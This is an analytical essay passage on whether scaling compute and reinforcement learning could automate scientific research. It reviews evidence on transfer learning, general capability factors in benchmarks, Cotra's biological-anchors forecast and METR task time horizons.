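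He then compared RL with pretraining. Earlier estimates suggested that a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, roughly the gap between successive GPT generations up to GPT-4, improved performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. If RL compute must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute for the same gain, matching that improvement would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

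Ord argued that scaling up RL was cheap only because so little was spent on it at first. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total training cost by about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. He expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, before cheap gains from RL ran out.

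Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this. When a model can already solve a problem by thinking for longer, that is often cheaper than more RL. But RL also enables models to do some tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference. Epoch AI also considers the figure of 10,000 poorly supported, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, Ord had few data points, and Khatri and colleagues' best method improved more than twice as steeply as an older one.

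The cost of longer reasoning also falls over time. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to reach the same score, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of performance generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, although it warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models.

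The two positions are largely compatible. Ord's comparison is good evidence that longer reasoning produced most of the early gains, at least for the one pair of models he studied. His millionfold figure is the product of several rough estimates, so it deserves little weight. Falling prices make it cheap to match earlier performance but not to improve on it, and a system for doing new science would presumably need a lot of reasoning from the most advanced models.

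### The trend over time

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures the combined effect of these inputs on performance. It merges results from dozens of benchmarks into one score, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Its later analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, found that record-setting reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for earlier record-setting models without reasoning. The record score rose from 150.3 in October 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, so the slowdown Ord expected was not visible by then.

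A steady rise over time relates performance to the date, so it is not a scaling law, and compute was not the only thing that changed over that time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that heavier RL, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another, so the trend cannot show how much each contributed. Plotting the index against scale instead is hard because companies rarely publish the compute behind their best models.

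The speed-up may not be general either. Epoch AI found it in the ECI, in a set of mathematics tests and in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete. Those measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can score a model's attempts during RL. A fourth measure, which allowed models only five attempts at unusual machine-learning puzzles and no outside tools, showed no speed-up, but it covered only about a year of models from before the change.

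Comparisons within one family of models come closer to isolating the effect of scale. In Epoch AI's table, Meta's Llama 3.1 scores 115 with 8 billion parameters, 125 with 70 billion and 129 with 405 billion. Making the model 50 times as large added about 14 points, roughly as much as the best score now rises in a year, and most of that gain came from the increase to 70 billion. The 8-billion-parameter version scores 17 points more than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, released a year earlier. Since the two are nearly the same size, better methods and much more training data must explain nearly all of that difference.

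Training for reasoning can also raise a score quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from DeepSeek-V3, which scores 133 on the index. R1 scores 140, a gain equal to about half a year of progress at the recent rate, and the uncertainty ranges for the two models don't overlap. Khatri and colleagues report that the RL for R1-Zero, a related experimental model, used only 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. However, part of R1's gain comes from the longer reasoning it writes out for each question.

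## Whether skill carries over from one task to another

The tests behind the Epoch Capabilities Index cover few of the things a scientist does. So a rise in the index is evidence about automating science only if skill at the tested tasks carries over to untested ones, which is the argument's third premise.

### What counts as transfer

Transfer is better performance on one task because of training on another. Other kinds of success can be mistaken for it. A network that learns from 1,000 photographs of cats and then recognises cats in new photographs has generalised within the same task. A network that learns to recognise cats and lorries together has trained on two tasks, but learning about cats may not have helped it recognise lorries. A model that has already seen the test photographs and their labels may have memorised the answers, a problem called contamination.

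A researcher can test whether skill carries over by training two networks of the same design on the same photographs of lorries. One starts from random parameters, and the other has already learned to recognise cats. The researcher then tests both on lorry photographs that neither has seen. If the second network does better, some skill has transferred from cats to lorries, provided that the cat photographs contained no lorries and that the first network had as much training time as the second.

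This comparison takes little compute for small image networks. For a large language model, it would require finding and removing every trace of a task from trillions of tokens, then paying for a second training run.

### Early evidence from vision

Some of the first good evidence came from OverFeat, a publicly available deep network trained on ImageNet. In *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) left its parameters unchanged and passed photographs from other datasets through it. For each new task, they trained a support vector machine on 4,096 numbers taken from one of the network's last layers. The table compares their results with those of the best earlier systems that did not use deep features. The last column shows the results after adding cropped and rotated copies of the training photographs and making a small adjustment to the numbers.

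| Task | Best earlier system | OverFeat features | With extra copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, 20 types | 71.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| Indoor scenes, 67 types | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| Birds, 200 species | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| Flowers, 102 types | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |

The object results are weak evidence of transfer because, as Razavian and colleagues admit, ImageNet covers more or less the same categories. The flower results are better evidence because OverFeat had not been trained to tell the 102 kinds of flower apart, and its strongest rival had help separating each flower from the background. But without extra copies of the images, OverFeat's features lost on three of the four tasks, so the wins depended partly on those copies. The features also did worse than older methods at finding other photographs of the same sculpture.

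In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured which layers transfer. They randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 categories into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first few layers of the A network, kept them fixed, and trained the remaining layers on B.

Copying one or two layers from the A network barely lowered accuracy on B. Copying more layers lowered it further, but only partly because the features suited A better than B. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues also froze layers of the B network and retrained the rest on B. Accuracy still fell when they split the network in the middle, because neighbouring layers had adjusted to one another and the retrained layers could not relearn how to work with the frozen ones. Features specific to A explained most of the loss only at layers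 six and seven.

Copying layers also worked less well when the tasks were less alike. Random halves of ImageNet are similar, since each contains six or seven members of the cat family, and copying as many layers as possible between them lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points. When A contained man-made objects and B natural ones, the loss was 25 points, although the copied layers still worked better than random ones.

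When all the layers could keep learning, networks with layers copied from a network trained on A were on average 1.6 points more accurate than a network trained only on B, even though B contained about 645,000 photographs. Networks that started from B's own layers and trained for just as long gained almost nothing, so the benefit came from having learned A.

### From English to Python

OpenAI's GPT-3 raised the same question for language. Developers had usually adapted a pretrained model to each task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on examples of that task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) instead tested GPT-3 by putting a few solved examples in its input before a new question, without changing its parameters. Larger models did much better at this, and GPT-3 sometimes came close to the best fine-tuned systems. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, it scored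 10–15 points higher with a few examples than with none.

GPT-3 still did poorly on some datasets, and the researchers doubted its results on others because its training text, which came from the web, may have included test material. Web text also contains translations, quizzes with answers and worked sums, so learning to predict it means training on many tasks at once. GPT-3's results therefore did not show how much training on one task had helped with another.

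Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, came closer to isolating transfer. They trained some models only on Python, a programming language, and pretrained others on English text before fine-tuning them on Python. They then asked how much extra Python a model without pretraining would need to reach the same loss. When Python was scarce, this formula fitted the answer:

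D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

*D_F* is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning, *N* is the number of parameters, and *D_T* is the extra Python that pretraining was worth. For the move from English to Python, *k* is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. A model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python gives

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁸

Pretraining on English therefore helped the model as much as training on about 140 million characters of Python would have, around 475 times as much Python as it received. Hernandez and colleagues' chart shows a multiple closer to 1,000 for this model, so the formula underestimates the benefit by a factor of about two.

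By the same formula, a model ten times as large gets about 2.4 times as much benefit from the same pretraining text and the same Python data. When the Python dataset was small, models trained only on it stopped improving as they got larger, while pretrained models kept improving. Transfer can therefore grow with scale, which matters for the argument about science.

The estimate also depends on the pretraining text. Replacing half of the English with code in other programming languages raises the estimate for the 40-million-parameter model to about 550 million characters.

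Web text contains some Python, which might explain the result. Hernandez and colleagues estimated that, before any fine-tuning, their larger models did about as well as if Python had made up 0.3% of the pretraining text. They then added that much Python to the text. If the models' skill had come from Python already in the text, this should have doubled the effective amount of Python. It rose 4.5-fold, so most of the original benefit must have come from text that wasn't Python.

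Pretraining can also hurt performance. When there was plenty of Python data to train on, small pretrained models did worse than models of the same size trained only on Python, as if their parameters had become too fixed to adapt. The formula also covers only one target, Python, and not reinforcement learning.

Later researchers extended this work to other tasks. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses scaling laws to estimate when collecting examples of the target task is more useful than additional pretraining. In image recognition, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that the amount of pretraining data had the largest effect on performance on the new task, followed by model size. The amount of fine-tuning data had a comparatively modest effect. This is encouraging for sciences with little data, provided that related data is plentiful.

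### One network for 604 tasks

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained DeepMind's Gato, a single transformer, on 604 tasks. They converted text, images and actions into one long sequence of tokens, extending the method used for language models. Gato used the same parameters for every task, whereas the DQN system of 2013 had needed a new network for each Atari game.

Gato is strong evidence for the argument's first premise, that one method can serve many purposes. It is much weaker evidence of transfer, because a network can learn 604 tasks without any of them helping it learn the others. Showing transfer would require comparing Gato with separately trained networks or testing it on tasks outside the 604.

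*SEAgent* (2025) compared ways of training an agent to use several computer programs. An agent trained on all the programs from the start did worse than specialists that had each learned one program. But a single model did better than the specialists combined when it was first taught from their successful attempts and then given more practice on several programs. Whether skills helped one another therefore depended on the order of training. Tasks outside the training set are still difficult, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls working across diverse environments and tasks a central challenge for such agents.

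### The general factor

Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 in mathematics and 45, 65 and 85 in law. A single number for each model, its overall level, then captures every difference between them. It would not be enough if the best model at mathematics were the worst at law. Principal component analysis summarises many tests with a single number for each model, by finding the weighted average of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible.

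Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 pretrained models on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three for about 97%. Within each family of models, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. They could also predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from its scores on simpler tests and the results of weaker models.

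Other datasets show a similar pattern. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor across 591 models and 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In human intelligence tests, the first component typically accounts for 40–60%, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 when both benchmarks came from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 when they came from different ones.

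These studies don't demonstrate transfer, because nobody changed a model's training on one task and measured the effect on another. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each.

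A company might, for example, pay chemists to write one set of training problems and lawyers to write another. Its next model would improve at both subjects even if training on one didn't help with the other. If its rivals did the same, scores in chemistry and law would rise together across the industry.

The choice of models can inflate the correlations too. Epoch AI warns that in a comparison running from GPT-2 to a 2025 model, the newer model will score higher on almost any test. Krakauer adds that companies train on overlapping internet text and aim for high scores on known benchmarks. He also reports that Ilić and Gignac interpreted their factor as achievement rather than intelligence. Exam results similarly show what a pupil has learned but not how the pupil would handle an unfamiliar problem.

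The results within model families are harder to explain away. Models in a family usually learn from similar data by similar methods and differ mainly in size and compute, yet the larger ones do better across subjects. Separate projects for each subject would not produce that pattern. But the pattern concerns tasks that the training data at least partly covers, and Ruan and colleagues' main analysis left out models trained beyond pretraining. Epoch AI suggests checking whether an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark also follows the general factor. However, outsiders cannot tell which benchmarks would be unusual for the models, because they don't know what the models saw in training.

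### Signs of specialisation

The general factor may be weakening as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Krakauer analysed models' scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. For models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation in scores. For those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, it accounted for 64%. The average correlation between tests fell from 0.90 to 0.43.

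Those figures come from only eight models in the earlier period and four in the later one, and Krakauer says four are too few to confirm a second factor. By the later period the best models were also nearing full marks on some of the tests, so the small differences left between their scores may be mostly noise. More generally, *One Capability or Many?* (2026) points out that the number of factors researchers find depends as much on the statistical rule they use to decide which factors to keep as on the data.

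In a larger set of benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the general component accounted for about half of the variation. The next component combined strength at using computers and doing office tasks with weakness at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 was among the lowest. Epoch AI takes this pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write software and that work did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics.

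Epoch AI notes that developers are investing heavily in RL training material for particular industries. This also suggests that skill doesn't carry over freely, since developers would have less reason to buy such material if it did, though they might still buy it even if transfer were good.

### Does training on mathematics help elsewhere?

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first compared more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that, for most of those that did well at mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other areas. Gains carried over better in models trained by RL than in those trained to imitate worked solutions, but the models also differed in many other ways.

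They therefore trained one model with 14 billion parameters in two ways, using the same mathematics problems. One version learned to imitate solutions by a stronger model. The other learned by RL, with a reward for each correct final answer. The average scores were:

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitating solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
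| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

"Other reasoning" covers science questions, programming, planning and medical questions. "Other tasks" includes following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. (Huan and colleagues print 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores they list average 51.0.)

Imitation more than halved the score on the other tasks, while RL improved it. Huan and colleagues found that RL changed the model's outputs much less than imitation did. RL mainly changed words that organise an argument, such as "But" and "So", whereas imitation also changed many words unrelated to the problem. RL reinforces the model's own successful attempts, so it is less likely to disrupt the model's other abilities.

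However, the average overstates how much mathematical skill transferred. More than half of the gain in other reasoning comes from the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. A model that has only been pretrained often fails to give its answer in the expected format, and training on any kind of question can correct that. On the other three tests, the average rose from 36.6 to 46.2. Scores rose by 15 points on science questions and 11 on programming, but by less than three on medical questions.

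### New abilities or old ones?

RL might teach a model to do something new or make it more reliable at something it could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, distinguished these by counting a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts looks hopeless when *k* is 1, but its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is

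1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 99.4%

One study compared models before and after reinforcement learning (RL) in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL versions did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts. RL had made some good solutions more common and seems to have made others too rare to appear.

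Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved. For 24 of them, at least one attempt used sound reasoning, so lucky guesses explain little of the model's success. They concluded that reinforcement learning draws on abilities from pretraining without adding to them, while imitating a stronger model can add new ones.

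*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a mechanism behind the limit. A common RL method compares the score of each attempt with the average for that problem. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problems it can't yet solve. Cai and colleagues gave their models a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of what the models could do, then continued with RL, and repeated this cycle for a total of three rounds. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points on average, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

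This shows that training that includes RL can extend a model's range, but a teacher model supplied the missing ideas. A system at the frontier of science would have no stronger model to imitate, so the result only partly answers Yue and colleagues. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled RL extended a model's abilities, and studies in which RL looked better when researchers graded the reasoning as well as the final answer.

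Yue and colleagues tested only open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and they suggested that more RL, or practice over many steps in an interactive environment, might achieve more. Their experiments are good evidence about RL at modest scale in early 2025, but they do little to establish a permanent limit.

Drawing out an ability a model already has may be almost as useful for automating science as adding a new one. If a computer can check the answers, a laboratory can run the model 256 times and keep the attempt that passes. Otherwise, somebody has to read 256 proposals and pick one, so a good first attempt matters a great deal.

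### From checkable answers to uncheckable ones

Much of science lacks the automatic marking that reinforcement learning relies on in mathematics and programming. There is no answer key for which of two questions a laboratory should spend the next three years on, or for whether an odd measurement is a discovery or comes from a dirty lens.

In the contingent world, Epoch AI writes, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." That would raise the cost of automating the checkable parts of research but would not prevent it, because companies could buy training problems in statistics, simulation and data analysis one field at a time. They cannot do the same for research judgement, because nobody knows how to score it quickly and reliably. People could rate a model's research plans, but they might reward plans that only sound good, and it may take years to find out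 whether a plan worked.

The third premise can therefore be weaker than a claim that every skill helps with every other. The argument mostly requires that skill learned on tasks with checkable answers carry over to tasks without them. Huan and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this, since it shows transfer only between tasks with known correct answers.

Some skill is likely to carry over, because even uncheckable tasks have parts that can be checked. For example, a good experimental plan needs a sample large enough to detect the effect, and a model can learn to calculate that size. A model may also have learned some judgement from the reviews, proposals and arguments between scientists in its pretraining data, which RL could draw out. However, Yosinski and colleagues found that transfer weakened as tasks became less similar, and choosing a research question is very different from solving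 an equation.

Researchers could test whether skill carries over by taking one model before and after RL on mathematics and programming, and asking both versions to propose experiments in, say, cell biology. Biologists would then carry out a random sample of each version's proposals, without knowing which version wrote which, and compare what they learned. Using old proposals with known outcomes would be quicker and cheaper, but those outcomes may be in the model's training data.

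## How much scaling is needed and how much is possible

If skill transfers only weakly to tasks that can't be graded automatically, more scale might make up the difference. The argument's fourth premise is that developers can scale far enough. Nobody has yet built a system that does most scientific work, so estimates of the scale required have to rest on an analogy or a trend. The best-known analogy is with the human brain, and the best-known trend is the increasing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

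### Biological anchors

In her 2020 report, Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train one model that would transform the economy once many copies of it were running. She split this question into how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods and when that much compute would become affordable.

Cotra started by estimating how much computation the brain does. It has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each fires about once a second. If each firing is equivalent to one to ten arithmetic operations, the brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had investigated this figure and doubted that the neurons, which are about a thousand times fewer than the synapses, did much extra computation internally. Cotra then multiplied the estimate by ten because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's. She gave Filan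 the example of an eye, which is smaller and sharper than a camera and takes fewer resources to make.

Her model therefore needs 10¹⁶ operations per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in one second. For reading, that is three or four words. The training compute is then

training FLOP = F × H × (number of data points)

*F* is the 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second. Cotra estimated that the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and the number of data points rises with the number of parameters. *H*, the effective horizon length, is how long the model has to act before its results show whether a change to it was an improvement. A language model gets feedback after every word. A program that plays the video game StarCraft may get feedback only at the end of a ten-minute game, when it has won or lost. In evolution, the feedback is whether an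 animal reproduces, which takes years.

Suppose training takes 20 trillion data points, a round number for illustration. The total is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP if the horizon is one subjective second, and 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP if it is a million seconds, or about 12 days. Cotra thought any horizon from one second to several years was plausible, and she called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

She dealt with it by using three horizon ranges for a brain-sized network and three anchors based on other analogies. The medians below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), a summary of her report.

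| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | training resembles a brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
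| Evolution | training resembles all the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Epoch AI gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%, but Cotra herself gave the short horizon 20%. She also gave an 80% chance that the long horizon, or something needing less compute, would be enough, which leaves 15% for the long horizon itself.

The lifetime figure starts from the 10²⁴ operations a brain performs in a billion seconds. Cotra raised it about a thousandfold, partly because GPT-3 had processed about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading without becoming transformative. For evolution, she assumed that the average ancestor was about as intelligent as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 operations a second. With 10²¹ such creatures alive at any time over 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ operations.

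The weights add up to 90%, and the other 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. Cotra also ruled out amounts of compute that companies had already used. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around a million dollars to train, and she reasoned that if a transformative model could be trained for so little money, somebody would already have done it. Her final estimate still spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

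### From compute to a date

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. She also assumed that, from 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country.

A rough calculation shows how these assumptions lead to a date. Taking two and a half years for the algorithms as well, effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows each year by a factor of

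1.32 × 1.32 × 1.41 ≈ 2.5

By the 6ND rule, training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The median for the medium horizon is 10¹¹ times as much. If training compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it would reach that level in about 28 years, in 2048. Cotra's full model also included the other anchors, limits on each trend and a burst of spending before 2025. It gave probabilities of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and she rounded her median to 2050.

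In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036, mainly because she had lowered the target. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work in machine learning would be enough, because such a system would speed up the development of AI that could do the rest of science. The lower target needs a smaller model and probably a shorter horizon, since programs give quick feedback. Deep learning had also kept improving over those two years.

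The Chinchilla result, by contrast, implies a later date in Cotra's framework. She had assumed that the data needed grows with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that it should grow in direct proportion, so training would take more compute. A commenter on her update asked how discovering a better way to use compute could delay anything. The delay arises only because Cotra fixed the model's size by comparison with the brain and then calculated the compute needed to train a model of that size. If a smaller model trained on more data could do the same job, the delay would disappear.

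### Is the brain a good guide?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach. He argued that people who don't understand how intelligence works can't get a reliable number by averaging guesses about it, and he expected a new kind of method to make the calculation irrelevant.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* illustrates the first of these complaints with an estimate of the number of car dealerships in America. Multiplying five guesses, each off by a factor of two, will typically give an answer within a factor of five of the truth, because some of the errors cancel. But the method fails if one of the guesses has no connection with reality. It argues that the computation in nematodes has no bearing on how humans evolved, and that an author who includes such a figure in the average should not expect readers to trust the other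 figures.

The best defence of the method is Karnofsky's argument, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, that its purpose is to set limits. The evolution anchor makes more sense as an upper limit than as an estimate, because evolution produced human intelligence and a search on that scale should therefore be enough. Lin, in *Biological Anchors external review*, disputes even this, because an enormous search would find nothing if it searched the wrong space. Evolution searched a space of possible designs that contained the human brain, but nobody knows how to specify a space of algorithms that contains general intelligence and that a computer can search efficiently.

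Lin's point is a good reason to doubt Cotra's 90% confidence that evolution's compute would be enough, but it matters less for her median. Cotra told Filan that the median barely changed when she gave all six anchors equal weight or kept only the three horizon anchors. The medium-horizon anchor is near the middle of the range, so the extremes roughly cancel. This stability doesn't show that the medium-horizon anchor is right.

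Cotra also deliberately left out some obstacles. She estimated when the compute would be affordable, but did not estimate when developers would have suitable data and training environments, and did not model regulation.

### How the forecast has held up

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the complicated model depended on just one or two trends, mainly the falling price of chips. He added that Cotra's forecast of progress in algorithms relied on a single paper about image recognition. Cotra had said that she had researched this part least.

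In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who had extended her model, with five years of data from Epoch AI. Scott Alexander's retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), builds on that comparison. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their assumptions about spending and chip prices were close, and most of the gap came from algorithms, which became about three times as efficient each year instead of the roughly 30% more efficient they had assumed.

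Better methods cut the compute needed to match AlexNet 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving it about every 16 months, according to the paper Cotra relied on. She assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers would find it harder to optimise for a transformative task than for a fixed benchmark. Alexander thinks the reverse is true, because matching AlexNet was an easy target on which researchers had already found most of the savings, while the hardest tasks left more room for improvement.

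With growth of 10.7 times a year, the rough calculation above gives about 2031 instead of 2048. Crox's rerun of Davidson's model, a more careful calculation, gives 2030 instead of the original 2043. Alexander concludes that the model was good but one bad parameter made its forecast wrong.

That conclusion is too generous, because the new data correct the growth rate but don't test the estimate of how much compute is needed. No transformative system exists to compare that estimate with. Alexander notes that 2030 matches current expectations, but those may be wrong too, and many of the people who hold them have read the same forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had made the more useful criticism that Cotra entered trends such as algorithmic progress as single values instead of ranges. This made the model overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance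 to dates as early as many people now expect.

Alexander considers the reasoning models of 2024 too small a change in the trend to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had expected. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a response to his retrospective, argues that they were the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned about, because they altered the relation between training compute and performance. In either case, Cotra's model could not have represented the change because it had no term for inference compute.

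### How METR measures time horizons

Another way to estimate how far AI has to go is to measure what AI systems can do, without reference to the brain. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this by the length of task a system can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method.

METR's researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, that range from a few seconds to many hours of work. They pay people with relevant skills to do them and record how long the successful attempts take. AI agents then try the same tasks several times each, and a program or a rubric scores the results. For each model, the researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the chance of success:

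P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h / t)))

Here *t* is the time a person takes, *b* sets how steep the curve is, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. If a model has a horizon of one hour and *b* is 0.6, its chance of success is about 77% on a 15-minute task and 23% on a four-hour one. The horizon measures difficulty, and the model itself may need far less than an hour.

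Cotra's horizon length describes how long training has to wait for useful feedback, whereas METR's time horizon describes the length of the tasks a model can do. A model that learned mainly from predicting the next token can still carry out a task that takes hours, and Cotra included her short-horizon anchor because of that possibility. Alexander argues that METR's results rule out this anchor, because models can already do tasks much longer than a few seconds and still aren't transformative, but his argument confuses the two quantities.

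### The trend and a working month

METR's measurements have risen quickly:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

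The values up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), before a correction that lowered some recent ones by up to 20%. In that table, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024 and roughly every seven months since 2019. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), gives a doubling time of about four months for the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

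A working month is about 167 hours. Getting there from 16 hours takes

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

If the time horizon doubles every four months, a model would reach a one-month horizon in about 14 months, around May 2027. If it doubles every seven months, this would take 24 months, until March 2028. A research project that would occupy one person for two years, or about 4,000 hours, is eight doublings from the current horizon. Models would reach that length in late 2028 at the faster rate and late 2030 at the slower one.

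These dates are less certain than the arithmetic makes them look. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of its current tasks are that long. The starting point is therefore only a lower bound, and the extrapolation covers the range where there is almost no data. In June, METR also described its results for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as not robust.

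A 50% success rate is also a low standard for research that other people have to build on. With *b* at 0.6, a model with a horizon of 167 hours would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 34 hours. For a 99% success rate, the limit would be about 50 minutes. The 99% figure is only a rough guide because fitted curves are unreliable at their extremes, but higher success rates clearly require much shorter tasks. A 50% success rate may be good enough when results are easy to check, but not when a mistake is discovered only after six months of experiments.

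Unlike most research, METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a way to score the result. The people whose completion times are used to measure task length usually start with little knowledge of the particular project. A scientist who has worked on a problem for years might take far less time than a capable newcomer, so a one-month horizon based on newcomers' times could correspond to much less than a month of that scientist's own work.

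Finally, like the Epoch Capabilities Index, this trend relates performance to the date, not to compute. It can't show whether scale alone would enable an AI system to do tasks that take a person a working month, and it would probably slow down if compute grew more slowly.

### Power, chips and cost

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. This was about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 had taken five years earlier. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024), in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, looked for whatever would stop this growth first. For each of four constraints, they estimated the largest training run that it would allow by 2030:

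| Constraint | Median limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Latency | 3 × 10³¹ |

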